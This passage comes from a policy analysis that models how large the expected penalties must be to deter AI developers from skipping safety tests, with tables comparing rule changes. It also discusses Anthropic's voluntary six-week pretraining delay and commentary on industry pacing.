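| Reputational loss, if customers were harmed | $2.5 billion | 15% | $282 million |
| Reputational loss, if outsiders were harmed | 0 | 15% | 0 |

The total is $52 million if outsiders bear the harm and $334 million if customers do. A developer that gains four weeks makes $115 million to $384 million. So it has a fair reason to run a test that protects its customers' files, but much less reason to run one that protects outsiders from a cyberattack.

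The damages line leaves out the worst accidents, for which the developer would be judgment-proof.

### Changing one rule at a time

Legislators can't do much about a developer's profit margin, but they can change how penalties work. Each row below shows the central case with one change.

| Change | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| None | $31 million |
| The developer must pay in cash during an appeal | $39 million |
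| A further $1 million a day for 180 days | $42 million |
| Every penalty includes a four-week EU ban on the new model | $42 million |
| The same ban, but worldwide | $88 million |
| The cap rises to 10% and fines stay at a third of the cap | $103 million |
| Mandatory outside testing raises the chance of a penalty to 80% | $165 million |

Requiring cash helps less than it would in Ireland, because interest already accrues during the appeal in the central case. Most of the remaining delay comes before the decision.

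Daily penalties look weak here because $1 million is too little for a company this size. Once the regulator has found the violation, the developer knows that each further day will cost it $1 million, or about $410,000 after reductions and delay, while the new model earns $4 million to $14 million a day in profit. To make the developer stop selling, the daily penalty would have to be about $10 million at the lower profit margin and $33 million at the higher one. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue would rise as the company grew.

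The worldwide ban adds more than the EU ban only because the EU accounts for a fifth of sales in this example. No European regulator can order a worldwide ban. Both versions assume that customers go back to the developer's older model. If they leave for a competitor, even a short ban could cost more than any fine in the table.

The 10% cap works only if the Commission uses it. A Commission that would have imposed $500 million anyway can ignore a higher limit.

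Outside testing has the largest effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If a developer needs a tester's report before it can release a model, it can hardly hide that it skipped the test.

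The 80% is a judgement, and it assumes that testers see the same model the developer will sell. Testers might also be slow to report a developer if they depend on developers for their next contract. The chance of a penalty would rise less for inadequate tests than for missing ones, because inadequacy is harder to prove.

Outside testing, a 10% cap and cash payment each leave the expected penalty below the profit from six weeks, which is $173 million at the lower margin, if adopted alone. Together they raise the expected penalty to about $700 million, more than the profit at either margin. Because their effects multiply, legislators who adopt only one get less than a third of the combined effect.

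### Developers that would wait anyway

This analysis assumes that a developer will break any rule it can profitably break. Anthropic's recent conduct is evidence against that. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay runs from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted it.

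No law appears to have required the delay, so the expected penalty for going ahead was zero. Under the assumptions above, the delay would cost Anthropic $230 million to $770 million in profit if it pushes back the release by the full six weeks. The company might catch up later, which would lower the cost.

Anthropic's legal structure gives it some room to do this. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by its founders also gets 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so outside shareholders can't easily overrule the founders.

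It is less clear that the delay was a sacrifice. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The shares had dipped below their offer price the week before, and Amodei announced several other things that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay itself. But a reputation for caution could well be profitable. Amodei says that many recruits join because of the company's responsible practices, and that rivals who lose candidates over those practices copy them.

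A voluntary delay is also hard to predict. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down on its own, and within weeks the company had done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it is against its short-term interests and sometimes doesn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns, arguing that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

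Companies also may not wait as long as the risk warrants. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably international coordination. Whether or not that is right, a company deciding for itself will stop delaying when the delay becomes too expensive, and Anthropic's delays are likely to get more expensive. It has committed to about $895 billion in spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and Williams calculates that it needs hundreds of billions in annual revenue to recoup its computing commitments.

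A developer that would run the tests for other reasons doesn't need a fine, so the penalty has to be high enough to deter the least careful developer, not the average one. A high penalty also helps careful developers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies warned that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If a rival expects to lose $700 million by skipping six weeks of tests, a company that runs them has less reason to fear falling behind. If the rival expects to lose only $31 million, the company is relying mostly on the rival to act responsibly.

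Amodei doesn't think good intentions are enough either. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and the November essay calls for regulation in addition to existing liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care. Anthropic would also have to follow such rules, but they would place a larger new burden on any competitor that had not planned to wait.
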